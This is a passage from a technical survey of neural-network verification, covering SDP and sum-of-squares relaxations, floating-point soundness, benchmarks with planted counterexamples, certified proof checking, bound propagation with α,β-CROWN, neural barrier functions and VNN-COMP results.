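| Linear program | Each ReLU lies in a triangle around its graph | Yes | Usually positive |
| Standard SDP | A positive semidefinite matrix replaces the products, with the entry for λ⁺λ⁻ equal to 0 | Yes | Usually positive |
| SDP with extra cuts | Also triangle inequalities or selected products | Yes, with a moderate number of cuts | Smaller or equal |
| Doubly nonnegative program | All products nonnegative, and every linear equation also in squared form | Yes | Often zero in small tests |
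| Completely positive program | The matrix is a sum of products xx' with x nonnegative | No, unless P = NP | Always zero |

For z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1, the largest value of z₁ + z₂ is 2. The linear program gives 3, because at x = (1, 0) its triangle inequalities allow each output to reach 1.5 instead of 1. The standard SDP gives 1 + √2, or about 2.41. Adding the triangle inequalities to the SDP doesn't lower its bound, because the SDP's optimum, where each output is about 1.21, already satisfies them.

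A single ReLU with input x between −1 and 0.1 shows the effect of the extra nonnegativity. Its output z is at most 0.1, but an SDP that bounds only the input allows z to reach 0.168. The doubly nonnegative program also requires (0.1 − x)z ≥ 0. Since xz = z², this means 0.1z − z² ≥ 0, which limits z to 0.1.

The completely positive program is exact because each vector x in the sum has nonnegative entries. If the products λ⁺λ⁻ add up to zero over all the vectors, each product must be zero, so every vector corresponds to a real run of the network. The program's value is then an average over real runs and can't be lower than the lowest value among them. In the doubly nonnegative program, the vectors may have negative entries, so nonzero products can cancel in the sum. The two programs agree for matrices with up to four rows, the same limit as for copositivity, but one ReLU with an upper and a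 lower bound on its input needs five rows.

Brown and colleagues tested the doubly nonnegative program on 100 random networks with two inputs, ten hidden units and one output. It was often exact, while the standard SDP never was. When they removed the nonnegativity of the products, the relative error rose to between 243 and 51,000, which makes the bound useless. Removing the squared form of the network's equations was almost as bad. Earlier SDPs leave out some of these constraints and partly compensate with bounds on each neuron, but their median gaps were orders of magnitude larger than the doubly nonnegative program's.

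### Low-rank and first-order solvers

The doubly nonnegative program has polynomial size, but standard interior-point solvers quickly run out of memory on it. In *(DNN)^2*, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of unknowns with Burer and Monteiro's method, writing the matrix as YY', where Y has two columns. A matrix with 1,000 rows then has 2,000 unknowns instead of 500,500.

The new problem is no longer convex, so a solver may stop at a local minimum. The value there can be higher than the true minimum, and a verifier that relied on it could then accept an unsafe network. The value is a valid bound only with a certificate that it is the global minimum. This certificate consists of multipliers that make a certain matrix positive semidefinite.

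Chiu and Zhang used the same factorisation for the standard SDP in 2023. In that setting, under a mild condition, the multipliers are unique and can be found by solving a linear system. The tighter program has many nonnegativity constraints, and with them the multipliers are no longer unique, so the ones the solver returns may fail even when others would work. Zhang and colleagues therefore search for multipliers that make the matrix's smallest eigenvalue as large as possible. This search is an SDP as large as the one they wanted to avoid. It can stop as soon as it finds any valid certificate, but they leave a fast search method to future work.

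On random networks of the same size as Brown and colleagues', the method matched the exact value in 95% of cases, and the certificate confirmed every match. Zhang and colleagues then varied the width and depth, testing 100 random networks per configuration. The deeper networks had four units in each hidden layer. The method reached the global minimum of the doubly nonnegative program in 84% to 100% of cases across configurations. That minimum equalled the exact value in all but two cases. In 0.075% of cases, the bound was exact but the certificate search timed out.

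These networks were small and untrained, and Zhang and colleagues call it an open question whether the program stays exact for larger, trained ones. They give run times only as a plot for a toy network with k hidden layers of k units, where all weights are 1 and the input is a single point. The low-rank method took longer than the interior-point solver for small k, but its run time grew much more slowly. The interior-point solver ran out of memory at k = 11, where the network has 121 hidden units.

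In 2020, Dathathri and colleagues had already reduced the memory needed for the standard SDP with a first-order method, which uses gradients and doesn't solve large linear systems. It works on the dual problem, where any choice of multipliers gives a valid bound after a correction for the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix. The method can estimate that eigenvalue using only forward and backward passes through the network, so memory grows linearly with the number of activations. Stopping early gives a looser but still valid bound, whereas an uncertified low-rank solution gives no bound.

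### Interior-point vanishing

Depth causes a separate difficulty for SDP solvers. Interior-point methods rely on strictly feasible points, matrices that satisfy all the constraints and have only positive eigenvalues. Without them, the gap between the primal and dual values may not close, and solvers can become unstable.

In *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how close the standard SDP comes to having no interior points. They trained networks with 20 neurons per layer on small images of handwritten digits and calculated how large the smallest eigenvalue of a feasible matrix can be. This maximum fell from about 2 × 10^−5 with two layers to 4 × 10^−9 with eight, shrinking by a factor of 12 to 23 for every two layers added. At ten layers, it was zero up to numerical error, and the solver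 finished on only 18% of problems even with 512-bit arithmetic.

If the decline continued at the same rate, the true value at ten layers would be around 2 × 10^−10, which is smaller than the numerical errors. The experiment therefore can't show whether strictly feasible points disappear or just become extremely scarce, though the difference hardly matters for a solver with ordinary precision.

One known cause is a neuron that is off for every permitted input, because it forces a diagonal entry of the matrix to be zero. Preprocessing removes such neurons when a quick bound identifies them, but it misses some. Ueda and colleagues also prove that a neuron with very small weights limits the smallest eigenvalue. But rescaling the weights barely improved the success rate, so small weights are probably not the main cause.

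Deleting the upper and lower bounds on neurons in the intermediate layers helped most. With full-size images and a solver at ordinary precision, two earlier SDP methods solved 2% and 14% of problems at ten layers and none at twelve. Without the intermediate bounds, the solver succeeded on all problems up to twelve layers and on 66% at sixteen.

Ueda and colleagues found that deleting these bounds loosened the result only slightly, and they conclude that the bounds do more harm than good. This is hard to reconcile with Brown and colleagues, who attribute much of the earlier SDPs' accuracy to the same kind of bounds. Ueda and colleagues compared the methods only on problems that all of them solved, which excludes most of the deep networks. Deleting the bounds can also loosen the result substantially. For the ReLU with inputs between −1 and 0.1, an upper bound of 0.1 on the output would lower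 the SDP's value from 0.168.

The doubly nonnegative program has no strictly feasible points at any depth. It contains each linear equation a'λ = c together with its squared form a'Λa = c², where Λ is the block of products. For the full matrix Z and the vector u = (a, −c), this gives u'Zu = c² − 2c² + c² = 0, so Z always has a zero eigenvalue. This limits what a failed certificate search in the low-rank method can prove, because Zhang and colleagues treat a failure as proof of a merely local minimum only under a condition such as strict feasibility. The bounds they do certify remain valid. Solving the linear equations for some of the variables beforehand would remove these zero eigenvalues.

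Ueda and colleagues expect first-order methods to be affected even more, but they did not test any. A dual bound is still valid without strictly feasible points, though the method may approach the best bound very slowly.

### Choosing the cuts

The full set of products may be unnecessary. In *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow*, Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis (2022) bound the largest error of networks that predict voltages, currents and power in an electricity grid. They solve a loose SDP, look for products of linear constraints that should be nonnegative but aren't, add the worst of them as cuts, and solve again.

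In one example, 398 linear constraints give 158,404 possible products. After four rounds of eight cuts each, the remaining violations were minimal, and the 32 cuts had made about 2,500 other products nonnegative. Every round gives a valid bound at least as tight as the previous one, so the procedure can stop when the bound is good enough.

Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis compared the SDP relaxation with added cuts to Gurobi, a commercial solver that searches for the exact answer, on networks with 25 to 100 ReLUs. They ran ten rounds with 150 to 350 cuts per round and gave Gurobi the same time. The SDP bound usually became tighter than Gurobi's within a few rounds. At the end, Gurobi's bound ranged from slightly tighter to orders of magnitude looser. Even with every possible cut, the relaxation can leave a gap between its bound and the exact answer. Nobody knows the best number of cuts per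 round in advance.

### Sums of squares

Sum-of-squares methods can systematically tighten the relaxation further. A polynomial that is a sum of squares can't be negative. It can be written as m'Qm, where m is a list of monomials and Q is positive semidefinite, so an SDP can search for such a representation.

One can prove that a matrix M is copositive by replacing each x_i with y_i² and showing that Σ M_ij y_i²y_j² is a sum of squares. This is equivalent to M = S + N. If the polynomial is not a sum of squares, one can multiply it by y₁² + … + y_n² and test again. One multiplication is enough for the pentagon matrix. Repeating this gives a hierarchy of tests that approaches the exact answer, but there is no general way to know how many multiplications a given matrix needs.

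The computation required rises steeply with the degree of the polynomials. With 100 variables and no special structure, Q has 101 rows for degree two, 5,151 for degree four, and 176,851 for degree six.

The same technique can prove stability for a neural controller. Three polynomial conditions exactly describe a ReLU with input z and output y: y ≥ 0, y − z ≥ 0 and y(y − z) = 0. The Lyapunov function can also depend on the outputs of the hidden units, which makes it piecewise polynomial in the state. The only loss then comes from limiting the polynomials' degree. Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025) point out in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* that deciding stability is NP-hard in general, even for a controller with a single neuron.

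Detailleur and colleagues extend the method to recurrent controllers and to polynomially described substitutes for tanh and softplus (a smooth version of the ReLU). They also examine local stability, where a function can decrease near the equilibrium even though the system is unstable. For example, the system x(k+1) = 2x(k) is unstable, yet V(x) = (x² − 4)²/5 decreases at every step that starts between −1/2 and 1/2, except at zero, because V has a local maximum there. A program that requires only a nonnegative function that decreases in this region would therefore have a solution. Earlier implementations stay sound by solving a second problem to find a set V ≤ γ that contains the origin and lies inside the region. Detailleur and colleagues propose two new programs that simplify this analysis and allow more candidate functions.

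### How tight a bound needs to be

A verifier needs a tighter bound when its systems are safe by a smaller margin. Suppose a control loop is stable whenever the Lipschitz constant of the network with three ReLUs is below 1.3. Diagonal multipliers take 0.3 seconds to prove that the constant is below this limit. If the limit is 1.2, only the complete set succeeds, and it takes twelve times as long. The two methods give different verdicts only for limits between 1.1817 and 1.2528.

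More generally, a relaxation whose gap is at most g accepts every system with a margin above g. It therefore accepts at least 90% of the safe systems if their margins are spread evenly between 0 and 10g, but it may accept none if their margins all lie between 0 and g. Training can push networks towards either case, since a designer can ask for a larger margin or optimise performance until almost no margin is left.

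Within each family, a tighter relaxation takes more computation, whether the verifier enlarges the groups of units, adds products or raises the degree. But the computation needed for a given improvement varies enormously. For W_a, searching for a better metric removed the whole loss while keeping diagonal multipliers, and in the power-flow example 32 well-chosen products gave much of the tightening that 158,404 gave. Adding constraints can even make the results worse in practice, as happens with the intermediate bounds in deep networks.

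## Whether a sound method stays sound on a computer

A soundness proof assumes exact real arithmetic, but verifiers and networks run on computers that round. An engineer can rely on an acceptance only if three conditions hold, any of which can fail on its own: the theorem behind the method is correct, the program does what the theorem describes, and the network in use is the one the program verified.

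LipSDP-Network failed because its theorem uses extra multipliers that depend on a false lemma. People usually check soundness proofs by hand. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) automates this check for verifiers that pass bounds through a network step by step. The designer writes down the rule for each operation. For example, a common rule for a ReLU whose input x lies between l < 0 and u > 0 is that the output is at most u(x − l)/(u − l). A logic solver then tests whether the rule holds in every network. The check covers only the mathematics, so the libraries that implement the rules can still contain errors.

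### What a solver means by "feasible"

SDP solvers use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about 16 digits in double precision, and stop once the constraints hold to within a tolerance. *In SDP relaxations, inaccurate solvers do robust optimization* (2018) models the resulting error by allowing each equation to be off by a small amount, such as 10^−8, and by relaxing X ⪰ 0 to X ⪰ −ηI for a small η. A matrix with an eigenvalue of −10^−9 may therefore be accepted as positive semidefinite. According to *Guaranteed Accuracy for Conic Programming Problems in Vector Lattices* (2007), solvers generally return matrices with a cluster of negative eigenvalues near zero.

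A network that isn't contracting can violate the contraction condition by less than the solver's tolerance. A single unit with w = 2 is unsafe, and at slope 1 its contraction condition requires 2P(1 − w) = −2P to be positive. If the solver returns P = 10^−9, this value is −2 × 10^−9, which is within a tolerance of 10^−8, even though the difference between two trajectories doubles every 0.7 units of time. Multiplying P by a positive constant doesn't change whether it proves contraction, so the verifier has to fix the scale, for instance by requiring P ⪰ I. The same problem affects the program that maximises t subject to M(D_k) ⪰ tI and 0 ⪯ P ⪯ I. If no suitable metric exists, the true maximum is 0, so a reported t of 10^−9 doesn't prove that one exists.

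*Computation of minimal periods for ordinary differential equations* (2025) notes that slightly negative eigenvalues are especially common near the optimal value, where the constraints are only just feasible. A search for the fastest provable contraction rate ends at such a point, so it is safer to find that rate and then prove a slightly lower one.

### Fractions and margins

A verifier can treat the solver's answer as a guess, round it to fractions and check the result exactly. A symmetric matrix is positive definite if and only if the determinants of all its top-left square blocks are positive, and a computer can calculate these exactly from fractions. For W_a, with rows (−1, 2.8) and (1.15, −1), and P = I, the top-left entry of M(D) is 2 or 4 at every vertex. The full determinants are 4 at (0, 0), 4/25 at (1, 0), 2671/400 at (0, 1) and 159/400 at (1, 1). These are all positive, which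 proves contraction. For W_b the determinant at (1, 0) is −41/100, so the check fails.

Vertex checks need the same care because eigenvalue routines also round. The smallest eigenvalue of M(D) for W_a is about 0.027, which double precision resolves easily. Scaling W_a up by about 1.36% brings this eigenvalue to zero, and very near that scale its computed sign is unreliable. One wrong sign among the 2^n vertices is enough for the check to accept an unsafe network.

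Rounding P and the multipliers does not invalidate the contraction LMI if the matrix has some slack. Sum-of-squares proofs are more sensitive to rounding because they contain equations, which the rounded values no longer satisfy exactly. *Computation of minimal periods* therefore projects the solver's answer onto a nearby rational solution of the equations and then verifies that the matrices are positive definite.

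This repair can fail when the constraints leave no slack. For example, the matrix with rows (1, x) and (x, 2) and the matrix with rows (2x, 2) and (2, x) are both positive semidefinite only when x = √2, so no fraction satisfies both constraints. For such cases, *Certifying solutions of degenerate semidefinite programs* (2024) constructs polynomial equations for which a correct solution is an isolated point, and solves them with numerical and algebraic methods.

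Solving the whole SDP exactly is rarely practical. *Synthesizing Invariant Clusters for Polynomial Programs by Semidefinite Programming* (2019) describes infinite-precision solving as an option only for small problems. *Synthesizing Invariants for Polynomial Programs by Semidefinite Programming* (2023) found that exact and arbitrary-precision solvers didn't scale to its benchmarks. The 2023 paper rounds the numerical answer, often to five decimal places, and then checks the candidate symbolically because rounding alone can give wrong results.

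The other repair keeps floating-point arithmetic but bounds its error. *Nonlinear Craig Interpolant Generation* (2019) uses the Cholesky algorithm, which tries to write a matrix as LL' with L triangular. If the algorithm succeeds in floating point, the matrix plus a known small multiple of the identity is truly positive semidefinite. A verifier can subtract that multiple beforehand, so that success proves the original matrix is positive semidefinite. For a matrix with 100 rows and diagonal entries up to 1, a multiple of about 10^−12 is enough in double precision. Directed rounding also bounds the error, by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up so that the true value always lies between them.

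Margins reduce the acceptance rate because the verifier rejects every safe system whose slack is smaller than the margin. A margin of 10^−12 excludes very few networks, but the margin must be much larger if it also has to cover the states between sample points.

### Contraction metrics with directed rounding

*Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (Preciado, 2026) trains a metric that varies with the state and then tries to certify it on a box of states. The metric meets the condition at state x if the largest eigenvalue g(x) of a certain matrix is at most zero. Suppose g changes by at most L per unit of distance and every state in the box lies within τ of a grid point. If g ≤ −Lτ at every grid point, then g ≤ 0 on the whole box.

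The verifier treats the stored 64-bit parameters as exact numbers, calculates polynomial coefficients as fractions and rounds the remaining bounds outward. It may use ordinary floating-point results to reject a metric but not to accept one, and it counts an overflow as a failure.

The margin Lτ can reject many valid metrics. When Preciado used a small neural network as the metric, 13 of 20 runs ended with a certificate on an 8,001 by 8,001 grid. Only one of those 13 metrics also passed on a 2,001 by 2,001 grid. Each check on the finer grid took about 11 seconds, compared with half a second for polynomial metrics on the coarser one. If the ratio of slack to L stayed the same in higher dimensions, the check would need about 2.4 × 10^11 points for four state variables and 4.1 × 10^17 for six.

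Splitting the box only where necessary is much faster than using a grid on these examples. For one polynomial metric, the verifier needed 121 boxes and took 0.12 seconds, while the grid took 3.2 seconds, although the two checks require slightly different margins. In a test with three state variables, 11 of 20 runs produced a certificate, typically with about 10,000 boxes.

Preciado also tested a model of two connected generators, whose states are the deviations δ and ω in their relative angle and speed. The three boxes allowed both states to vary by up to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 in either direction. The main learner, which retrains on points where verification failed, certified a contraction rate of 0.05 in all 20 runs on the smallest box but in no runs on the larger two. Increasing the verifier's box limit eightfold added two certificates on the middle box, so two valid metrics had gone uncertified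 under the original limit.

Preciado then checked a fixed matrix P with rows (1, 1/2) and (1/2, 2), chosen by hand. With k = cos(δ + π/3), the contraction condition requires the matrix with rows

(k − 1/10, 2k − 4/5) and (2k − 4/5, 4/5)

to be positive definite. The matrix is affine in k, so checking the two ends of k's range is enough, as with the slope box. On the smallest box k lies between 0.27 and 0.7, and the determinants at these values are 0.0684 and 0.12. The fixed matrix therefore certifies that box without any training, so the neural metric's success there doesn't show that a neural metric was needed.

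The fixed matrix fails on both larger boxes. On the largest, no constant metric can work, because k becomes negative near one edge and the Jacobian there has a positive eigenvalue. These certificates apply only while trajectories stay in the box, so Preciado uses an energy argument to find a smaller region that no trajectory leaves.

### Planted counterexamples

Careful arithmetic doesn't help if the program has a bug, and bugs are hard to notice when nobody knows the right answer. In a 2023 verification competition, the verifier Marabou reported that it had verified every instance of a benchmark of vision transformers (image classifiers built on the same architecture as language models). No participant found a counterexample, but these results later turned out to be unsound.

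Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench*, a set of small classifiers with known counterexamples, to test whether verifiers are sound. For each selected input, they chose a random point near the edge of the permitted region and trained the network to misclassify it. The loss rewarded only a narrow misclassification, because an obvious one would be easy to find. At the same time, they trained the network to resist attacks on other inputs, including attacks from the previous 300 training rounds. They then discarded every planted point that stronger attacks could find, including an attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks, and a verifier that reports a proof for any of these instances is wrong.

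| Verifier | False proofs | Instances in supported networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 10 or 7 | 206 |
| NeuralSAT | 10 or 4 | 206 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | 206 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 186 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 186 |

Where the table gives two numbers, the first is for splitting on activations and the second for splitting on inputs. All the false proofs by α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT involved networks with average pooling, which replaces each small window of an image with its mean. Both verifiers use a library called auto_LiRPA, which computed average pooling as if the window always moved by its own width. Its developers have since fixed the error. Because two verifiers can share a bug, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Marabou's false proofs involved tanh networks and vision transformers. Its developers suspect a problem in the connection to an external solver,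 but the cause remains unknown.

A score of zero doesn't prove that a verifier is sound, because each run was limited to 100 seconds and a verifier that times out returns no false result. One could test vertex checks similarly, for example on the 50-unit network described above that fails only at the all-on vertex.

### Proofs that a second program can check

If a verifier outputs a certificate, a much simpler program can check it. Marabou can produce such certificates for ReLU networks. It splits the problem according to which units are on or off until the linear constraints in each case contradict one another. By Farkas' lemma, every such contradiction can be proved by a short list of weights that combine the constraints into an impossible inequality. Suppose an unsafe output requires y ≥ 4, the network computes y = 2a − b, and in the current case a = 0 and b ≥ 0. Combining these gives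 4 ≤ 0, so the case is impossible.

In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a checker for these proofs in Imandra, a theorem prover with exact arithmetic. They also proved in Imandra that if the checker accepts a proof, the constraints have no solution. Part of this argument shows that the two cases of each split cover all possibilities.

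Desmartin and colleagues tested the Imandra checker on a vehicle collision network with 137 ReLUs and a robot controller with 32. Marabou took an average of 5.4 and 5.6 seconds per problem, respectively, and Imandra took another 24.6 and 26.7 seconds to check the proofs. Marabou's own checker, written in C++ without a proof of correctness, took 0.003 and 0.03 seconds. Both checkers accepted all 456 proofs, each smaller than 5 megabytes. To keep the proofs within what the Imandra checker covers, the researchers switched off some of Marabou's shortcuts for tightening bounds, which are important for larger networks. The Imandra checker also doesn't prove that Marabou translated the original network and property into constraints correctly.

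A contraction certificate from the basic LMI is much simpler to check. For 50 units it consists of 1,325 numbers, and checking it takes only one exact test of a matrix with 100 rows. To confirm the result of a vertex check, a second program would have to repeat all 2^50 tests.

### The network that runs

None of these checks covers differences between the network in exact arithmetic and the network as a computer runs it. In double precision, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0 when calculated from left to right, but 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. The order of additions can change with the hardware, the software library or the number of inputs processed together, and can vary between runs on the same machine.

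Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depends on the precision or order of the arithmetic. The networks classified 98% of handwritten digits correctly in some environments and about 0.1% in others. Eight verifiers were tested: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. All of them detected the easiest order-dependent network, but none detected the hardest one or the precision-dependent one. More exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't solve this, because it only gives a more accurate answer about the network as computed in exact arithmetic.

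Szász and colleagues conclude that a verifier needs information about the deployment environment. If the precision, rounding and order of operations are fixed, interval bounds that follow the same order are sound. Otherwise the bounds must cover every possible order. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard, and they don't offer a verifier that covers them all. Since they designed the networks to fail, we can't tell from the results how often ordinary networks have this problem.

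Contraction limits how much rounding error can build up over time. If the distance between trajectories shrinks by a factor ρ at each step and every computed step is off by at most δ, measured in the same metric, the computed trajectory stays within δ/(1 − ρ) of the exact one. With ρ = 0.9 and δ = 10^−6, this bound is 10^−5. But δ must cover the arithmetic the computer performs, and in double precision a single addition can be off by 1 if the calculation passes through numbers near 2^53.

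When a controller runs in a feedback loop, the equations that model the machine may also be wrong. Preciado gives a condition, based on bounds on the errors in the equations and their derivatives, under which a certificate for the model also holds for the real system. In one test both errors were at most about 0.0005, yet they used up 95% of the certified margin. Preciado could calculate the bounds because the true equations were known, but measurements alone don't provide these bounds.

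## Verifying larger networks: bound propagation, splitting and networks built to pass

A network with a few hundred units can be too large to verify by either full enumeration or an SDP with a free metric. Verifiers for larger networks start with bounds that take little computation, then check the cases those bounds leave open. A designer can also train the network until simple bounds are enough to verify it, or build it from a formula that only produces contracting networks.

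### Two lines for each unit

Bound propagation replaces each activation with two straight lines, one on or above its graph and one on or below it. Suppose the input s of a ReLU lies between l and u. If u ≤ 0 the output is 0, and if l ≥ 0 the output is s, so a single line is exact either way. If l < 0 < u, the unit is undecided. The upper line then joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u), and the lower line is αs for any α between 0 and 1.

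For an input between −1 and 2, the upper line is (2/3)(s + 1). Its largest error is 2/3, at s = 0, where the ReLU gives 0. The lower line's largest error is 2 with α = 0, at s = 2, and 1 with α = 1, at s = −1. Choosing α = 2/3 keeps the error within 2/3 everywhere, but that isn't always the best choice, because some errors affect the later layers more than others do. The verifier α,β-CROWN therefore adjusts the values of α by gradient ascent to get the best final bound.

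*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the verifier uses these lines to bound a network's output. To bound an output F from below, the verifier writes F as a weighted sum of the last layer's units. It replaces each unit with a positive weight by its lower line and each unit with a negative weight by its upper line. It then expresses the result in terms of the previous layer and repeats the step until only the inputs x remain. This gives F(x) ≥ a'x + b for every x in a given box. The signs of a determine the corner of the box where the right side is smallest, so no search is necessary. If that smallest value is positive, F is positive on the whole box.

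Drawing the lines requires l and u for every unit. The verifier computes them by running the same procedure on each unit's input, starting with the early layers. One pass takes about as long as computing a gradient.

The two-unit network from the comparison of relaxations shows how this tightens the bound. It has z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1, and the largest value of z₁ + z₂ is 2. Each unit's input lies between −2 and 2, so treating the units separately gives a bound of 4. The upper lines are (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 and (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1. Their sum is x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. This equals the linear program's bound and doesn't require a solver.

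### Splitting what the bounds leave open

Branch and bound removes the remaining error by dividing the problem into cases. The verifier can, for example, split an undecided unit. In the "on" case it adds the constraint s ≥ 0 and sets the output to s, and in the "off" case it adds s ≤ 0 and sets the output to 0. Both are exact, so the unit no longer contributes any error. The verifier must prove both cases to prove the original problem.

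In the example, switching z₁ off leaves only z₂, whose upper line is at most 2, so this case needs no further splitting. Switching z₁ on gives the bound 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, which still reaches 3, so z₂ must be split too. The bound is then 2x₁ with z₂ on and x₁ + x₂ with z₂ off, and neither exceeds 2. Three cases are therefore enough to prove the exact maximum of 2, instead of all four on-off patterns.

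With k undecided units, there are at most 2^k cases. Once every unit's state is fixed, the network is affine, and a linear program over the inputs that produce those states gives the exact answer. Branch and bound therefore starts with relaxation alone and, if it has to split every undecided unit, ends up enumerating activation regions. β-CROWN, a component of α,β-CROWN, avoids most of the linear programs by using multipliers to add each split's constraint, s ≥ 0 or s ≤ 0, to the propagated bound.

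A time limit determines how far along this range the verifier gets. A machine that handled a million cases per second could fully split 31 undecided units in an hour and 36 in a day. In practice many cases close early, as the first one did above, so the number of undecided units doesn't predict the running time well. Stopping at the limit never makes the method unsound, because the verifier accepts only when it has closed every case. It does lower the acceptance rate, most of all for large networks and networks that are safe by a small margin.

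The other way is to split the box of inputs. Cutting the example at x₂ = 0 lowers the bound from 3 to 8/3 on each half. Further cuts can prove any limit above 2, but not 2 itself, because some small box always contains a point where a unit switches. The advantage of input splitting is that it also works for smooth activations such as tanh, which have no on and off states, and for the equations of a controlled machine. α,β-CROWN usually cuts the input for which |a_i| times the width of the box is largest, since that input affects the bound most. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of boxes at once.

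Verifiers can also reuse results from one case in others. If certain unit states contradict each other, the verifier can skip that combination in every other case. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, turns this into proof rules whose steps a separate program can check with exact fractions. The paper proves that the rules are sound but only outlines the experiments, so we don't know how much time the rules would save.

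### Stability, contraction and safety as bounds over a box

α,β-CROWN proves inequalities over boxes, but a stability proof usually concerns a set such as V(x) < ρ, where V is a Lyapunov function. Requiring V to decrease on the whole surrounding box would reject many valid functions. Li and colleagues instead write the condition as a choice between alternatives. For a system in discrete time with next state g(x), every x in the box B must satisfy

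V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) ∈ B, or V(x) ≥ ρ.

Here κ is a number between 0 and 1. A trajectory that starts in the box with V < ρ then stays in the box, and at every step V falls to at most 1 − κ times its previous value. This rules out what happened in the Hyperlyve example, where a trajectory left the certified square at once.

As with Hyperlyve, numerical bounds can't establish whether the condition holds at the equilibrium itself. The simplest example in the tutorial uses κ = 0.1 and tests whether V(g(x)) − 0.9V(x) is below 10^−6. Passing this test proves that V falls to about 10^−5 if the trajectory stays in the box, but not that V reaches zero.

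In continuous time, the condition contains the gradient of V. The verifier adds the gradient calculation to the network and bounds its steps like any other operation. It also checks that no trajectory can leave through a face of the box while V ≤ c₂, and it leaves out a small set V < c₁ around the equilibrium. A successful check proves that every trajectory starting in the box with V ≤ c₂ reaches V ≤ c₁ in finite time.

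For contraction, Li and colleagues compare a state x with a nearby state x + δ and require the distance between them to shrink by a factor ρ at each step, in a metric that may vary with x. This requires only continuous dynamics, so it covers ReLU controllers without special treatment of their kinks. But x and δ are both inputs to the verification problem, so a system with ten state variables gives a problem with twenty inputs. The GPU corner checks described earlier bound derivatives instead, so they keep the original ten. Li and colleagues' test also assumes that another proof, such as the Lyapunov check, has already established a set that trajectories don't leave.

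A control barrier function h extends the barrier certificates of the earlier section to machines whose control input has not yet been chosen. At every state with h ≥ 0, some permitted input must satisfy dh/dt ≥ −αh, where α is now a fixed positive rate. If the permitted inputs form a polytope, the verifier only has to take the maximum of dh/dt over the vertices, because dh/dt is linear in the input. If each of m inputs has an upper and a lower limit, there are 2^m vertices, which is manageable because machines usually have few actuators.

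### Barrier functions with hundreds of units

Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, tested this kind of check on barrier functions that are tanh networks. Their method needs linear bounds on the gradient, which is a product of one matrix per layer. Ordinary bound propagation doesn't handle products of two varying quantities, so they use McCormick's inequalities. If p ≥ p₀ and q ≥ q₀, then (p − p₀)(q − q₀) ≥ 0, and multiplying out gives

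pq ≥ q₀p + p₀q − p₀q₀,

which is linear in p and q. Upper limits give a second such inequality. The best of these bounds is off by at most a quarter of the product of the two ranges, so halving both ranges cuts the error to a quarter.

The method divides the state space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions) and tries to prove or refute the condition on each one. If it can do neither, it cuts the simplex across its longest edge and tries again. The experiments ran on a consumer graphics card with 6 gigabytes of memory. For comparison, Vertovec and colleagues also ran the solver dReal on the networks for systems without control input.

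| System | State variables | Hidden units | Regions | Time (s) | dReal (s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barrier 2 | 2 | 128 | 1,432 | 1.7 | 635 |
| Barrier 3 | 2 | 128 | 3,554 | 5.8 | 1,820 |
| Barrier 4, aircraft avoiding an obstacle | 3 | 128 | 25,446 | 25 | timed out |
| Darboux | 2 | 512 | 9,142 | 145 | timed out |
| 2D control | 2 | 136 | 4,608 | 5.9 | – |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | 128 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 | – |

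The method certified 100% of the state space in all six cases. The six trained networks aren't a sample from any stated distribution, so this result isn't an acceptance rate in the sense used here. The method was more than 300 times as fast as dReal on the two systems that dReal also finished.

Larger networks and additional state variables slow the method in different ways. The Darboux network has four times as many hidden units as the first one and needed about six times as many regions, and each region took about 16 milliseconds instead of about one. The cart-pole network is no larger than the first, but its system has two more state variables and it needed 2,000 times as many regions. If another two state variables multiplied the number by 2,000 again, verifying a network of the same size would take about 50 days. The dynamics also differ between these systems, so this is only a rough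 guide.

The certificates don't cover what a trajectory does after it leaves the chosen box. The condition requires h to be negative at unsafe states inside the box but requires nothing at the box's outer faces, so a trajectory can leave while h is still positive. In the 2D control system, dx₂/dt = −x₂² + u₂, where u₂ is at most 1/2. Once x₂ falls below about −0.71, no input can stop it from falling further, and the trajectory leaves through the bottom of the box. Li and colleagues' Lyapunov test addresses this problem with an extra condition on the faces.

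### What competition results measure

The annual verification competition VNN-COMP tests verifiers on common hardware. Eleven teams submitted tools in July 2026, and α,β-CROWN won (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The previous year's competition had eight teams (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

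The benchmarks include vision transformers and a network called vggnet16_2022. The standard VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, has about 138 million parameters, far more than any network in the control examples. But the number of parameters is a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify. When a property lets the input change only slightly, most units can't switch, so the verifier has few cases to split.

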